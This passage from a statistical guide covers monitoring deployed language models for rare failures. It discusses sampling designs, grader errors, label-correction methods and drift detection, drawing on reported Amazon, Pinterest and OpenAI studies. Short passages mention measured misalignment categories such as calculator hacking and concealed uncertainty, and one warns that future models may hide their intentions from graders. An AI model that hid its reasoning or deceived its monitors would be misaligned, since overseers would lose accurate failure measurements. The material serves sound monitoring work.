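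A better classifier helps more than a better allocation. Suppose the classifier still flagged 100,000 turns but caught 490 of the 500 failures. With Neyman allocation, the standard error would fall from 270 to 120. To get the same improvement with the old classifier, the developer would need to grade five times as many turns.

The failures a flag misses also limit how much it can reduce the variance. Even if grading the flagged turns took no effort, the developer would still have to estimate the other 100 failures from a nearly uniform sample of the log. A flag that catches a share $r$ of failures can therefore reduce the variance by at most a factor of about $1/(1-r)$. If it catches 80%, the limit is a factor of five, and Neyman allocation achieves 3.5.

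### Keeping every turn within reach

The flagged-only design's estimates average 400, and labeling more turns would not bring that average to the true 500. Its typical error in this example is only about 110, well below the 270 of Neyman allocation, because it misses only 100 failures. But the sample would look the same if the unflagged turns contained 100,000 failures. Developers train or prompt classifiers on failures they already know about, so new failures may well be among the turns this design ignores.

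A very small sampling probability removes the bias but creates a very large weight. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling, which can make an intractable problem easy, can also give infinite variance. The variance can't be infinite in a finite log, but a single failure with a weight of 100,000 would make the estimate useless.

Hesterberg's solution is defensive mixing, in which a fraction $\lambda$ of the draws stays uniform and the rest follow the score:

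$$q_i = \lambda\,\frac{1}{N} + (1-\lambda)\,q_i^{\text{score}}$$

Every turn's probability is then at least $\lambda/N$, so its weight is at most $1/\lambda$ times its weight under uniform sampling. For a rare failure, the variance is also at most about $1/\lambda$ times that of uniform sampling, however bad the score is.

Hesterberg generally uses a $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5, with larger values when the score may be a poor guide. In the worked example, 0.1 would be a mistake because it corresponds to the design in which nine-tenths of the sample is flagged, whose standard error of 710 is worse than a uniform sample's. The equal split corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.5, and Neyman allocation, the optimum, to about 0.84. A classifier that misses a fifth of the failures isn't good enough to justify a mostly non-uniform sample. With one that catches 98%, the optimal $\lambda$ falls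 to about 0.59.

Defensive mixing matters even more when a developer uses one sample to measure several things, as OpenAI does with its 20 failure categories. Sampling by a violence score may not help find calculator hacking, and may even make it rarer in the sample. Hesterberg gives an example in which importance sampling reduced the variance for a rare event by a factor of 37 but increased it for the overall average by a factor of 1,433. In his simulations, when 10% of draws were uniform, the rare-event estimate was about 33 times better than with simple random sampling, and the estimate of the average was only about four times worse. When 50% were uniform, the rare-event estimate was 19 times better and the estimate of the average was 1.2 times worse.

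### Sampling by severity

A developer may care more about total harm than about the number of failures. In that case, the value recorded for turn $i$ is its cost $c_i$ instead of a 1 or a 0, and the estimate of total harm is

$$\hat{H} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{c_i}{\pi_i}$$

Severity affects which turns the developer draws and how much each failure counts. The weight is still the inverse of the inclusion probability.

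Hesterberg's ideal design draws each item in proportion to its ordinary probability times the size of the quantity measured. No one knows a turn's cost before grading it, so the developer can instead apply Neyman allocation to costs. For a rare failure with cost $c$ and rate $p$, the standard deviation of the cost per turn is about $c\sqrt{p}$. A failure that costs 100 times as much as another should therefore get as many labels even if it is 10,000 times rarer.

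The earlier comparison used invented costs of \$1 for a fabricated fact and \$100,000 for a deletion of company records, which happens once in 10 million turns. If deletions can occur only in the 1% of turns in which the model has permission to change records, their rate in those turns is one in 100,000. The standard deviation of the cost per turn is then about \$316 in that group and under 6 cents elsewhere. Neyman allocation based on cost would assign 98% of the labels to that group. If the developer counted every failure equally, the group would get about 1%.

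Out of 20,000 labels, roughly 19,650 would go to turns with write access. The expected number of deletions in the sample would be 0.2, a hundred times the 0.002 expected in a uniform sample, but there would still be an 82% chance of finding none. The other 99% of traffic would get only about 350 labels, too few for a useful estimate of how often the model fabricates facts there. A developer who needs both rates should set a minimum number of labels for each group or keep a separate uniform sample.

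### Amazon's test of combined stratification and importance sampling

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two methods to monitor deployed classifiers. The preprint, from two researchers at Amazon, addresses the case in which a team can order only one batch of labels and so can't adjust the sample as results arrive. It divides the log into strata and uses importance sampling within each one:

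$$\hat{\epsilon}_{SIS} = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{k=1}^{n_j} z(x_{jk})\,\frac{p_j(x_{jk})}{q_j(x_{jk})}$$

Here $w_j$ is the share of the log in stratum $j$, $n_j$ is the number of draws from it, and $z$ is 1 if the classifier got the item wrong. A uniform draw from the stratum would pick an item with probability $p_j$. The actual draw picks it with probability $q_j$, which is proportional to a power of the classifier's score. The estimator is unbiased if every item has a positive $q_j$. The researchers consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible because estimating the variances would take many labels. They instead allocate draws in proportion to each stratum's share of the log, $n_j = n w_j$.

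They derive conditions under which this beats each method on its own. It beats ordinary stratified sampling when

$$\sum_j w_j\,\Delta_j < 0$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the change in variance within stratum $j$ caused by sampling according to the score instead of uniformly. The score can therefore do harm in some strata, provided the gains in others outweigh it.

The published condition for at least matching importance sampling alone is

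$$\sum_j (r_j - w_j)\,T_j + \text{Var}_{S \sim r}(\epsilon_S) \ge 0$$

where $r_j$ is the chance that importance sampling without strata draws from stratum $j$, $T_j$ is the variance of the weighted results within it, and $\epsilon_j$ is its error rate. The proof uses one symbol both for an item's weight relative to the whole log and for its weight within its stratum. These differ by a factor of $w_j/r_j$, so the condition is exact only when the two shares are equal in every stratum. If $T_j$ is the variance calculated with the within-stratum weights, the general condition is

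$$\sum_j w_j\left(\frac{w_j}{r_j} - 1\right)T_j + \text{Var}_{S \sim r}\!\left(\frac{w_S\,\epsilon_S}{r_S}\right) \ge 0$$

The variance term favours stratification, which fixes the number of draws from each stratum instead of leaving it to chance. The sum can be negative when importance sampling alone would have taken extra draws from the strata with the noisiest results, because proportional allocation removes those draws.

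With proportional allocation, it makes more sense to stratify by something other than the risk score, such as topic or product, and use the score to set sampling probabilities within each stratum. If the developer in the worked example instead used the flagged and unflagged groups as strata, only 200 of the 20,000 labels would go to flagged turns, and the standard error would be 499, almost the same as for a uniform sample. Importance sampling that put half its draws on flagged turns would have a standard error of about 320.

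Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the designs on six fully labelled datasets, with 250 to 1,000 simulated samples for each result. Relative efficiency is the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of the design. A value of 9 means random sampling would need about nine times as many labels to be equally accurate.

| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Importance sampling alone | Combined method |
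|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary industrial data | 0.44% | 500 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary industrial data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| MNIST (images of handwritten digits) | 0.99% | 100 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 2.46% | 50 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits (pen-based recognition) | 3.78% | 80 | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 18.83% | 750 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

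Most of the gain on MNIST comes from importance sampling, since stratification alone had a relative efficiency of 0.95. The combined method's advantage at 100 labels is not much larger than the simulation error, but the method also did better at the ten other sample sizes tested. The breast cancer result is a better argument for strata. The score was a poor guide on that dataset and made importance sampling worse than random sampling, but the combined method still did better than random sampling.

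The combined method lost in three cases in the table, but only the Digits difference is clearly larger than the simulation error. The Digits strata were partly based on the classifier's confidence, which also determined the importance weights, so proportional allocation may have cancelled some of the benefit. The combined method also did worse than random sampling on the credit data, where its relative efficiency was 0.93 with 300 labels and 0.87 with 600.

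The score exponent made more difference than the strata did. The combined method's MNIST figure of 8.97 uses an exponent of 0.25. With 0.5, it reached 14.36, and importance sampling alone reached 12.56. Adaptive importance sampling, which updates the draw probabilities as labels come in, scored 10.31 at 100 labels, better than the combined method at the lower exponent but worse at the higher one. A developer with one batch of labels can't try several exponents and keep the best, so the higher figures are a less reliable guide to what to expect.

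### Pinterest's daily prevalence estimates

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. It estimates the share of views that went to policy-violating content, so an item with a million views counts a million times as much as an item with one.

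The system gives item $j$ a sampling weight of

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \varepsilon)$$

where $C_j$ is the number of views that day and $s_j$ is a risk score from the site's safety models. In production, the exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, so the chance of selection is roughly proportional to views times risk. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps every item's probability above zero, and an item without a score can get the day's median. In the simulations, $\varepsilon$ is one millionth, enough to prevent a zero probability but not to keep weights small as defensive mixing would.

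A platform with tens of millions of items a day needs to draw the sample without holding them all in memory. For each item $j$ with weight $w_j$, the system picks a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and calculates $-\log(U)/w_j$. It keeps the $m$ items with the smallest results. A larger weight tends to give a smaller result, which makes selection more likely. If $\tau$ is the largest result kept, item $j$'s inclusion probability is approximately $1 - e^{-w_j\tau}$, so the system stores $\tau$ to calculate the probabilities later.

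A language model then labels the sampled items using a prompt that policy experts have reviewed. The risk score never serves as a label. For draws with replacement, where $p_i$ is the probability of picking item $i$ on one draw and $Y_i$ is 1 for a violation, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_{i} C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_{i} C_i / p_i}$$

This is the Hansen-Hurwitz ratio estimator, which divides the estimated number of violating views by the estimated number of all views. The 95% interval for each daily estimate extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. The system stores each sampled item's views by country, content age and part of the site, so analysts can also calculate rates for those groups from the same sample.

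Adding the risk score increased the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three unnamed policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues keep the absolute rates confidential and don't report how much narrower the production intervals became. But in their simulation of 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violating, adding the score raised the share of violations in a sample of 10,000 from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by about 46%. Without the score, narrowing it that much would take about 3.4 times as many labels.

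A sample with more violations can give a less precise estimate of their rate. When the researchers raised the exponent $\gamma$ from 1 to 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval became 2.9 times wider because a few items had very large weights. They recommend the smallest exponent that finds enough violations.

Another simulation made the risk score progressively less informative, as if it had gone stale. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, but the interval widened by 27% under moderate deterioration and 63% under severe. This matches the theory, because the sampling probabilities remain known even when the score is bad.

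Pinterest's dashboards track both the number of violations and the Kish effective sample size, a measure of how uneven the weights are:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}, \qquad a_i = \frac{C_i}{p_i}$$

In the stale-score simulation, the effective sample size barely changed, although the intervals became much wider because the sample contained fewer violations. The formula can also understate precision. In the earlier example, it gives the equal split an effective sample size of about 10,200, but the split's estimate is as precise as one from a uniform sample of about 49,000 turns.

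### How well the evidence carries over to language models

The weighting formulas apply to chat logs as well as to images or credit records, because they require only known probabilities and correct labels. The reported gains are less transferable because they depend on how rare the failures are and how well an easily computed score predicts them.

The failures in these studies are mostly much more common than the severe failures of a language model. The lowest error rate in the Amazon tests was 440 per 100,000 items, while GPT-5.4 had 13.7 violence failures per 100,000 turns. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), a companion paper on Pinterest's experiments, reports that two content categories made up about 3.6% and 1.3% of views before extra filtering.

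Violations also seem to be fairly common on Pinterest, judging by the published sensitivity of its system. In one policy area, 10,000 labels a day are enough to detect a 5% relative change from one week to the next. Under the researchers' planning formula, that requires a daily relative standard error of about 3.3%, which takes at least about 900 violations among the 10,000 labels. If this is the area where sampling by risk score multiplied the violations found by 10.8, as the lettering of the areas suggests, the underlying rate is at least about 0.8% of views. That rate is a rough inference from rounded figures, but it is about 20 times the rate of hate failures in the GPT-5.4 traffic. Dobi and colleagues also show that labelling errors distort an estimate more as the true rate falls.

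*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) provides some evidence at much lower rates. It presents an adaptive method for problems with one positive case per million or more items, such as record linkage (finding entries that refer to the same person or thing). The method had a lower average mean squared error than existing methods for the same number of labels. But matching records usually resemble each other, which helps the sampler find them, whereas a harmful model response may look much like a harmless one.

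Good scores are probably much easier to find for some language-model failures than for others. For violence or hate, a content classifier is a natural choice, and the task is close to Pinterest's. The Amazon tests mostly used the classifier's uncertainty about its own answer, which is less promising for fabricated facts because a model can state a false claim with confidence. For a failure that nobody has described yet, there may be no useful score. A Pinterest item can also have many views, so grading one popular item covers much of what users saw. Sampling by views has no equivalent for logged turns because usually only one user sees each turn.

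Developers can test a score on their own logs before relying on it. OpenAI's uniform sample of GPT-5.4 traffic, for example, should contain about 96 violence failures. Running a cheap classifier over those turns would show what share it flags. If it flagged 80%, the 95% margin of error would be about eight percentage points, which is precise enough to estimate how many labels the classifier could save. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) uses importance sampling to test classifiers on rare categories with far fewer labels, but failures that the classifier scores very low remain hard to find. Developers can't run this check for a failure that has never appeared in a uniform sample. They can use synthetic examples to test whether the classifier detects the failure as they imagine it, but it may look different in real traffic.

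## What do grading errors do to the measured rate of a rare failure?

The sampling formulas so far assume that the grader labels every turn correctly. When a failure is rare, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless turn in a thousand can produce far more false alarms than there are real failures.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless turns that it passes, and its false positive rate is one minus the specificity. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged turns that are real failures. It depends on the grader and also on the prevalence $\theta$:

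$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,\theta}{s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)}$$

where $s$ is the sensitivity and $f$ the false positive rate.

Suppose 5 turns in 100,000 contain a failure, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%.

| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Harmless turns | 100 | 99,895 | 99,995 |
| All turns | 104.5 | 99,895.5 | 100,000 |

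The grader flags about 105 turns. About 4% of these are real failures, and the measured failure rate is 21 times the true rate. Perfect sensitivity would add only half a failure to the count. Raising the specificity to 99.99% would cut the false positives to 10 and raise the share of flagged turns that are real failures to 31%.

OpenAI's graders must have far fewer false positives than this on ordinary traffic. Even if every self-harm label that Williams and colleagues counted for GPT-5.4 were wrong, the grader's false positive rate would be only about 3.7 per 100,000, which is a specificity of over 99.99%. But we can't tell from the measured rate how many of the labels are right. At a false positive rate of 2 per 100,000, more than half of them would be wrong.

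### Pinterest's label-error analysis

Dobi and colleagues worked out how labelling errors affect Pinterest's estimates of policy-violating content. If $\theta_L$ is the rate that the language model's labels give, the relative bias is

$$\frac{\theta_L - \theta}{\theta} = \frac{f}{\theta} - (1 - s + f)$$

Missed violations can lower the measured rate by at most 100%. False positives raise it by about $f/\theta$, which has no such limit and grows as violations become rarer. With a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%, the measured rate is 90% too high and about half of the measured violations are false. If the sensitivity were 50%, the measured rate would still be 50% too high.

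The two kinds of error cancel when $\theta = f/(1-s+f)$. For the grader in the table above, that is about 1%, so any rarer failure will look more common than it is.

Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity acceptable. It normally publishes the measured prevalence uncorrected, but corrects it when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of that prevalence, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect.

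If the grading model makes more mistakes on popular or risky items, error rates measured on conveniently chosen examples will be wrong. Pinterest therefore has people check a random part of each day's weighted sample and applies the same weights to their results. Error rates on a test set can be very different from those on production traffic. On one of Pinterest's expert-labelled test sets, GPT-5.4's false positive rate was 2.7 percentage points below that of a single human reviewer, so the reviewer's rate must have been at least 2.7%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that rate would make nearly all measured violations false. Presumably the test set contains many borderline items and the reviewer does much better on ordinary content.

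### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If a developer knows the grader's error rates, it can work backwards from the share of turns the grader flags. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model graders. The expected share of flagged turns is $a = s\theta + f(1-\theta)$. Solving for $\theta$ gives

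$$\hat{\theta}_{RG} = \frac{\hat{a} - f}{s - f}$$

In the example, $(104.5 - 100)/0.899$ gives the correct 5 per 100,000. If the true specificity is 99.91% but the developer assumes 99.9%, the grader flags 94.5 turns and the corrected rate is $(94.5 - 100)/0.899$, or about −6 per 100,000. If the true specificity is 99.89%, the corrected rate is 16 per 100,000, more than three times too high.

The developer would need trusted labels for about 12 million harmless turns to measure the specificity precisely enough. This figure assumes a target standard error of one per 100,000, or 20% of the true rate, and comes from the variance formula that Dobi and colleagues give. Counting failures directly in a trusted random sample would be just as precise with about 500,000 turns. When false positives greatly outnumber failures, the correction takes more trusted labels than counting directly.

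The same thing has happened with published results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports corrected rates for recommendations from several catalogues. For the film catalogue MovieLens, specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The correction works better for common events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a GPT-5.4 grader that judged whether pairs of reviewers had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At those error rates, a raw rate of 20% barely changes, one of 5% falls to about 2%, and any below 3.2% becomes negative.

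*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting the denominator, $s - f$, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. That check is sensible for common outcomes, but it wouldn't reveal the problem in this example. The denominator is large, at 0.899, and the problem comes from subtracting two nearly equal numbers in the numerator.

### False positives in a lightly sampled stratum

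Stratum weights multiply false positives as well as real failures. In the earlier example of a log with 500 failures, the developer graded 10,000 high-risk turns, each with a weight of 10, and 10,000 low-risk turns, each with a weight of 990.

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, the grader would flag about 36 real failures and 20 harmless turns. About ten of the false positives come from the low-risk group, and each of them adds 990 to the estimate. The estimated total is therefore about 10,450 instead of 500, even though 64% of the flagged turns are real failures.

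A uniform sample would have the same bias on average. The bias is easier to overlook in the stratified sample, because a much larger share of positive labels are correct there than in the log as a whole. The stratified estimate also varies more, since one false positive in the low-risk group adds almost twice the true total. When Pinterest's measured rate rises unexpectedly, its staff rerun the labelling and send the positives that most influence the estimate to policy experts before accepting the rise as real.

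### Grading the flagged turns again

A developer can have a stricter grader or a person check every flagged turn. This takes little work when failures are rare, because only about 105 turns in every 100,000 are flagged. If the second check confirms 95% of the real failures and rejects 99% of the false positives, about 4.3 real failures and one false positive remain. The measured rate is then 5.3 per 100,000, with a predictive value of 81%.

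The 99% may be too high, because every harmless turn the second grader sees is one the first wrongly flagged, and if both are similar language models, they may well make the same mistakes. If the second grader rejects only 90% of these turns, the measured rate is about 14, nearly three times the true rate. Showing human graders a model's verdict, as the labeling form did in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, also tends to pull them towards agreeing with it.

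A second grading also can't recover failures the first grader missed. It can only reduce the count, and here it lowers the overall sensitivity from 90% to about 86%.

### Checking the unflagged turns

To find missed failures, people have to check a random sample of the turns the grader passed. In the example, one in 200,000 of those turns contains a failure, so they would need to read about 600,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they read 3,000 and find none, the 95% upper bound from the rule of three is 100 missed failures per 100,000 turns, which is 20 times the true prevalence.

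A check of that size is still worth doing because it can expose a grader that misses something common. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe such a case from their company, which runs an automated ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 generated test conversations, the automated quality check flagged nothing, while human review confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan-Gladen correction cannot correct this result, because when the grader flags nothing, the formula's numerator is zero or negative whatever error rates the developer assumes.

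The model grading those conversations had often detected the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, but the pass/fail check used only crashes and a few fixed rules. So a system's sensitivity can be near zero even when its grader detects many of the problems. Sensitivity might be higher with real customers, because the test conversations overrepresented difficult scenarios.

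Human labels also contain errors. Two people independently labelled 80 of the company's conversations. One flagged 15 as defective and the other flagged 9, including 8 that the first had also flagged. In seven of their eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate the average error of the machine labels and subtracts it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the estimator as

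$$\hat{\theta}_{PPI} = \hat{a}_n - (\hat{a}_m - \hat{t}_m)$$

Here $\hat{a}_n$ is the share of turns that the grader flags among the $n$ turns with only a machine label. In the $m$ turns with both kinds of label, the grader flags a share $\hat{a}_m$, and the share of failures according to the trusted labels is $\hat{t}_m$. The term in brackets is therefore the grader's average error. The estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is, provided that the trusted labels are correct and cover a random sample of the same traffic. A tuned version, known as PPI++, uses a factor $\lambda$ to decide how much to rely on the machine labels:

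$$\hat{\theta}_{\lambda} = \hat{t}_m + \lambda\,(\hat{a}_n - \hat{a}_m)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ it is the original estimator, and with $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the machine labels.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, even the original version of prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as the Rogan-Gladen correction. When they tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, the 90% intervals for a win rate averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide with tuned prediction-powered inference and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen. But the outcomes in their simulations had a prevalence of 10% to 90%, at least 2,000 times that of the failure in the example here.

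Their variance formulas also apply to rare failures. The table assumes a true rate of 5 failures per 100,000, a million machine labels and 10,000 trusted ones. The last column uses the second grader described above, with its optimistic 99%.

| Method | Standard error per 100,000, original grader | Standard error per 100,000, after second grading |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels only | 7.1 | 7.1 |
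| Rogan-Gladen | 35 | 4.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 32 | 4.2 |
| Tuned version with the best $\lambda$ | 6.9 | 4.0 |

With the original grader, ordinary prediction-powered inference is much worse than ignoring the machine labels. The 10,000 trusted turns contain about ten false positives, and one more or one fewer changes the estimate by 10 per 100,000. The estimate would be negative about 40% of the time. The tuned version avoids this by setting $\lambda$ to about 0.04, so it hardly uses the machine labels.

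For a rare failure, machine labels can remove at most a share of the variance roughly equal to the grader's sensitivity times its predictive value, which is about 4% for the original grader and 69% after the second grading. Removing false positives therefore improves precision much more than adding machine labels.

According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the tuned method is never less precise in large samples than an estimate that ignores the machine labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) qualifies this for small samples, because the developer has to estimate $\lambda$ from the trusted labels. For normally distributed data, one version of the method helps only if the correlation between machine and trusted labels exceeds $(m/2 - 2)^{-1/2}$. With $m$ = 10,000 trusted labels, the threshold is 0.014, well below the original grader's correlation of about 0.20. However, labels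 that are almost all zero are far from normally distributed, and the number of trusted failures is what matters.

In this example, the 10,000 trusted turns contain 0.5 failures on average, and there is a 61% chance that they contain none. If they contain none, the trusted labels show no relationship between the grader's flags and real failures, so the estimated $\lambda$ is zero. The tuned method then gives a rate of exactly zero, and the usual error bar has zero width. The developer has to use the rule of three instead, which gives an upper bound of 30 per 100,000.

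### When the grader can't see the model's reasoning

OpenAI's graders read the candidate model's chain of thought when they look for misalignment, but outside researchers usually can't. To find out how much this matters, Williams and colleagues replayed public WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, graded the responses with and without the reasoning, and compared the resulting rates with those measured in production. Across the misalignment categories, the rates were wrong by an average factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115).

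The companion post by Sheahan and Carroll covers more models and reports higher figures, 3.6 with the reasoning and 4.0 without. The average changed little, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a doubtful answer as certain.

These results are weak evidence that reasoning is unimportant. The paper covers only nine misalignment categories, so the test could easily miss a real difference. Much of the error also comes from WildChat being older and different from current traffic, which could hide the effect of a change in grading. For categories that OpenAI defines partly by the model's reasoning, such as fabricated facts, a grader that sees only the answer has to guess.

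Williams and colleagues also warn that future models may reason in ways that are harder to read or learn to hide their intentions. Graders would then catch a smaller share of failures, so the measured failure rate would fall even if the models behaved no better.

### Using one grader for the forecast and the outcome

OpenAI keeps its graders fixed so that a change in grading can't create a gap between the forecast rate and the observed rate. But grading errors that affect both rates don't appear in the comparison.

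False positives and missed failures distort the measured rate differently. Suppose the replay's true rate is 5 failures per 100,000 turns and the true rate after release is 20. The grader in the first table would measure 104.5 and 118, so the rate after release would appear only 13% higher than the replay's forecast, when it was actually four times as high. A grader with no false positives that misses 90% of failures would measure 0.5 and 2. The fourfold difference would be correct, but both rates would be ten times too low.

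The low rates in OpenAI's study limit how much false positives can explain. For calculator hacking, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the measured outcome was 35.2, so the grader can reveal a bad forecast. The low rates do not limit how many failures the grader misses. If GPT-5 Thinking failed to recognise a kind of deception, it would be missing from both the forecast and the outcome.

A fixed grader may also have different error rates on different models. Fiedler had language models grade the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to biology questions. One grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is zero for random guessing, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. In these tests, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. For a rare failure, a much smaller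 difference in error rates is enough to mislead. If a new model's writing style raised the false positive rate from 0.10% to 0.12%, the measured rate would rise by 20 per 100,000 without any additional failures.

A different grader can expose some of these errors. Sheahan and Carroll worried that an OpenAI grader might favor OpenAI's models when it ranked models from several companies, so they repeated the ranking with o3. Only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed order. That suggests the ranking doesn't depend on one particular grader, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. Human reviewers would be a more independent check, and looking for false positives would take them little work because OpenAI's sample of GPT-5.4 traffic should contain only about 26 turns with a self-harm label.

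## Which changes in traffic does drift detection see, and which does it miss?

A failure rate measured on one month's logs may be wrong for the next month, however good the sampling and grading were. Grading new logs takes time and money, so developers often rely on an automatic drift alarm instead.

### Changes in inputs, behaviour and standards

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish feature drift, a change in the distribution of inputs $P(X)$, from concept drift, a change in the outcomes that go with a given input, $P(Y \mid X)$. With a language model it helps to split the second term, because the outcome depends on both the model's response and the standard by which someone judges it. If $x$ is the prefix, $r$ the response and $y$ is 1 for a failure, the prevalence is

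$$\theta = \sum_{x,r} P(x)\,P(r \mid x)\,P(y=1 \mid x,r)$$

Input drift changes $P(x)$. For example, a chat assistant probably gets more tax questions in the weeks before a filing deadline.

Behaviour drift changes $P(r \mid x)$. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the chatbot Grok on X received answers from a model with an altered system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message). xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

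A change of standard alters $P(y=1 \mid x,r)$. If a government changes a tax rate, an answer that was correct in March can be wrong in April, even though the question and answer are word for word the same. A developer can raise its failure rate in the same way by tightening its policy on medical advice.

A detector that uses only user messages can detect input drift and some side effects of other changes, such as more complaints. To detect behaviour drift directly, it also has to use the responses. Comparing texts can't reveal a change in the grading standard, because the texts haven't changed. To measure that change, the developer has to regrade a fixed set of old turns under the new standard.

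### How a detector compares two periods

The developer first chooses a reference window, such as the second week after release, and a current window to compare with it. Whole weeks are safer than single days because weekend traffic differs from weekday traffic.

Next, software reduces each conversation to a summary that it can compare with others. The summary can be a few features such as length and language, a structured description with fixed fields, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. Any summary loses information, and Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) point out in *Failing Loudly* that it is easy to construct a shift that leaves the summary unchanged. If the fields are topic, language and length, for example, a rise in disguised requests for malware could look like ordinary programming traffic.

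The software then calculates a distance between the windows. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel $\kappa$, a function that gives a high value to similar conversations and a low one to dissimilar ones. With $m$ old conversations $x_i$ and $n$ new ones $x'_i$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2-m}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}\kappa(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}\kappa(x'_i,x'_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x_i,x'_j)$$

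The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the average similarity within the old window, plus the average within the new one, minus twice the average between them. It is close to zero if both windows come from the same distribution. Computing it means comparing every pair of examples, which is about 200 million comparisons for two windows of 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues tested it on at most 1,000 new examples.

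Another method is to train a classifier on half of each window to tell old conversations from new ones, then test it on the other half. If nothing has changed, it should be right about 50% of the time, and a binomial test shows whether its accuracy is further from 50% than chance would explain. The classifier also ranks conversations by how new they look, so a person can read the ones that caused the alarm.

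For structured descriptions, the simplest comparison is a binned divergence. The software counts the share of conversations in each category and compares the two sets of shares, $P$ and $O$. The Jensen-Shannon distance is

$$d_{JS}(P,O) = \sqrt{\frac{\tfrac12 \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12 \sum_i o_i \ln\frac{o_i}{m_i}}{\ln 2}}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+o_i}{2}$$

It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the windows have no category in common.

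Finally, the developer needs a threshold, which a permutation test can provide. The test mixes the two windows, splits the mixture at random many times, and recalculates the distance for each split. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the result is significant at the 5% level. A developer who runs this test every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year. There will be more if one busy user fills much of a window, unless the shuffling keeps each user's turns together.

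### Why a global test misses a rare failure

Suppose one failure rises from 1 to 10 per 100,000 turns and nothing else changes. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of turns, is

$$0.00010 - 0.00001 = 0.00009$$

A window of 10,000 turns contains an average of 0.1 cases of the failure before the rise and one after it. Even after the rise, 37% of windows contain none. The table compares this with a harmless change, in which holiday planning grows from 5% to 10% of traffic and turns about it fail no more often than other turns. The figures are for a detector that recognises the failure or the topic perfectly.

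| | Failure rises tenfold | Holiday planning doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in a window of 10,000, before and after | 0.1 and 1 | 500 and 1,000 |
| Total variation distance | 0.00009 | 0.05 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.006 | 0.08 |
| Accuracy of the best possible old-or-new classifier | 50.0045% | 52.5% |
| Held-out turns before that accuracy is significant | about 330 million | about 1,100 |
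| Extra failures per 100,000 turns | 9 | 0 |

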